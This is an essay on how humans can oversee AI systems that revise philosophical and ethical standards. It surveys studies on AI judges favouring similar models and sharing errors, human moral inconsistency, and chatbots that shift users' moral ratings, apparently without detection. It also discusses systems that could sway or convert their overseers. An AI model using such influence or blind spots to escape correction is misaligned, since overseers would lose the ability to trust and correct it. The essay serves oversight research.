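Some philosophical questions may have correct answers that human reflection would never reach, and a system that found them would fail Carlsmith's test. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even AIs that fell short would probably be closer to those answers than humans are. The post's main argument is an analogy with evolution, which did not select people for philosophical knowledge but gave them some anyway. Developers will aim at clear thinking more directly, so they should do better. The analogy depends on the claim that philosophers already know some of the answers, and philosophers disagree about which ones they know.

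The post describes two plans for overseeing such systems. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This could allow improvements that graders would reject if they judged by agreement. Each grader must recognise better philosophy than it can produce, which people can often do. But the post concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case better reasoning would not lead to one answer. The first graders would also have to decide how to weigh rigour against, say, imagination, and later graders could inherit any mistake in that weighting.

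The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", which might differ in how they weigh simplicity against fit with the data. Developers would compare the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust the most successful one on questions nobody can check. This would give the scientist the outside test she lacked for choosing between her two weightings. If systems that gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 predicted 80% of experiments correctly, and those that gave it 0.3 predicted 70%, she would have a good reason to prefer 0.7 for predicting experiments.

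It is less clear whether she should also prefer it in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog grants that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about uncheckable ones, and that success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two systems could also disagree about whether it is permissible to harm one person to save five but give identical forecasts, so their records would be equally good however long the test went on.

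### Do AI judges favour systems like themselves?

Developers already use language models to grade other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do.

Two accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82%. Suppose they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%. An older measure of similarity divides the extra agreement by the most there could have been:

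(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer. They then had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy, since the more similar models might also have been better. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

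These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four families compare pairs of answers from those families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own answers. They compared how different judges treated the same family, because comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others mixes bias with answer quality. That simpler comparison made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. The figures below are the average share of support a family received, with ties counting as half.

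| Family judged | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Adjusting for human verdicts on some of the same pairs did not reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If familiarity is part of the cause, AI judges may be too lenient towards systems that reason as they do, and also biased against a new way of reasoning simply because it is unfamiliar.

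A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because the judges' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The ten judges are therefore equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the paper's figure. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

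Using judges from different companies is not a complete solution, because they may still make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when the judges share a prompt. More capable judges are less easily swayed by the order of the answers, but their mistakes may also be more alike. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a similar result by Kim and colleagues for more than 350 models. These findings weaken Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion that we could trust AIs on philosophical questions where different models agree, because the models might all be making the same mistake.

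The judges in all these studies assessed answers. None was asked to approve a new standard of reasoning, where shared mistakes would be harder to detect. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share. An overseer can do that for arithmetic, but when standards are in dispute, people may not agree on which examples to trust.

### How steady are human judges?

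Human verdicts vary too, even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, the number of children they supported and any past violent crimes. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and they did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

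An overseer whose answers vary this much could easily mistake noise for a change of standard. Suppose she gives her usual answer to hard cases 80% of the time, independently each time. Two of her answers to the same case will then differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If she judged 100 hard cases before and after a month of working with a new system, about 32 of her verdicts would change even if the system had no effect on her.

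Some of the changes in the kidney study were less random. Many participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should copy this change if the participants had worked out what they really cared about, but not if they were tired. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. The participants were also lay people judging imaginary patients, so doctors making real decisions might be steadier.

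Conversation with an AI system can move people's standards in a particular direction. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and others with a neutral chatbot. Most of them rated the acts again two weeks later. The average ratings were as follows:

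| Chatbot's instructions | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argue for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Avoid moral discussion | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests, but doesn't directly show, that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

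An AI system may also affect an overseer without trying to persuade her. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed not to recommend an action or promote any value. Others first read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked with a model gave personal concerns more priority over social ones than those who had read the list, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which nobody did with AI. Overseers who record their verdicts immediately after talking to a system may therefore judge differently than they would later.

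### Which changes in an overseer are legitimate?

An overseer who changes her mind while working with a system may have learned something. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems will inevitably influence what people value, so the aim should be to keep that influence within acceptable bounds. They propose several conditions, including that the influence should not leave a person's wants, goals, identity and values in lasting conflict with each other, and that she should not regret the course of events when she judges it by the preferences she ends up with. They would also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs.

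A system that completely converted an overseer could meet the first two conditions. Her new values might fit together perfectly, and she would approve of the change afterwards, just as people may come to approve of Paul and Sunstein's nudges. The limit on the size of the shift would prevent the conversion, but it would also prevent an equally large improvement.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to use people's reasons to separate changes they would endorse after further deliberation from those caused by pressure or manipulation. A ranking of preferences can't do this, because it shows what someone prefers but not why. It would record a society's rejection of slavery in the same way as an arbitrary shift in taste. Suppose an overseer used to count every emotional appeal as manipulation and now allows some. If she can describe a case where the old rule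 would have stopped a doctor from conveying how serious an illness was, other people can consider whether the exception makes sense. They have less reason to trust the change if she can say only that the old rule no longer feels right. Asking for reasons is a useful check, though a capable system could also supply her with them.

Researchers who study real conversations face the same problem. The instructions for classifying transcripts in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) count a change of values as a distortion if the user does not endorse it or it conflicts with the user's authentic values. The instructions also note that people naturally refine their values through dialogue. Someone still has to decide which values are authentic, and the transcript may not contain enough information to tell.

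It also matters how the overseer's standards changed. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new outlook (facing the choice and making it one's own), being converted to it by coercion, and drifting into it through inertia. Ji notes that a person can keep formal responsibility for a decision while an AI system shapes what she pays attention to and how confident she feels. An overseer in that position could sign every approval and still have drifted into the new standards.

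An overseer might not notice that her values and the AI's have gone wrong together, because the system would keep agreeing with her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this possibility with a mathematical model of people and their AI assistants. The probability that a person uses the assistant is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ is how much she minds a mismatch. If γ is 1, a distance of 1 gives a probability of 0.37, and a distance of 0 gives 1. The formula doesn't include how well either set of values suits the circumstances, so both can be wrong while she trusts the assistant completely. The paper calls this a trust trap. Tying the assistant to a fixed record of her past values doesn't solve the problem, because in the model this pulls her back towards those values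 when circumstances have changed.

### What Anthropic says about revising Claude's values

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and lists "several Claude models" among the contributors. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, saying that all its other guidance should be consistent with it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic also calls it a "living document" and asked for comments from previous versions of Claude and from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

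Anthropic can judge a change to its more detailed guidance by the constitution, but it has no higher document by which to judge a change to the constitution itself. Claude can help by pointing out contradictions or describing cases where a rule would give a strange result, and people can check these points for themselves. Its overall approval is harder to interpret. Earlier models learned their values before the new text was finished, so they judge it by something like the old standard. A model trained on the new text may endorse it because of that training.

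A second AI system may not provide an independent check on what a model says about itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tend to match the model's description of itself, whereas human ratings of the same behaviour do not.

Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the constitution. An overseer who approves a new text has therefore not yet examined the standard the trained model will follow. When Liang and colleagues rewrote their statement of values for coding agents, they found that even careful rewording can make a difference.

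### Four practical tests

A developer could run a reversible trial, using the new standard in a limited setting for a few months and keeping the old version of the system ready. Overseers would then see consequences that nobody had predicted. Carlsmith suggests a similar approach for research, letting AI systems reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a secure environment. A trial would miss harms that take longer to appear or that arise only when the stakes are higher. As Carlsmith points out, good behaviour has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones the first time it matters. The developer also can't restore the overseers' old standards as it can the old software, and the changes Teng and colleagues measured were still there after two weeks. Overseers should therefore write down before the trial which results would make them end it.

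**Testing on clear cases.** Overseers could check that the new standard gives the right answer wherever the old one is clearly right, for instance by condemning brainwashing. This would expose serious faults, but finding rarer ones takes many cases. A standard that goes wrong in 3% of such cases still has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in a hundred of them. The test would miss errors that the two standards share. It also can't settle the cases in dispute, since two standards can give the same answer about brainwashing and different answers about emotional rhetoric.

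Overseers could require a new standard to explain the old one's successes, as van Fraassen requires of new theories, but a capable system could probably invent a plausible story for any track record. They can make the test harder by giving the system past decisions it has not seen and asking it to predict which turned out badly. This works for medical diagnoses or engineering designs, where people can agree on what went wrong. It would miss faults in a standard for ethical questions, where, as Carlsmith says, there is no such feedback.

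**Judges not exposed to the new system.** A developer could keep a group of people away from the new system and ask them to judge the same cases as the overseers who work with it. Both groups should judge each case several times, so that ordinary inconsistency isn't mistaken for the system's influence. Suppose 80% of the overseers approve of the new standard and 40% of the unexposed group do. The developer could then give the unexposed group the evidence and arguments in writing, prepared by people, without letting them talk to the system. If their approval rises to 75%, most of the difference probably came from arguments that anyone can examine. If it stays at 40%, the system may have swayed the overseers, or the new standard may take practice to appreciate, as music did for Callard's student, and adding more judges would not show which.
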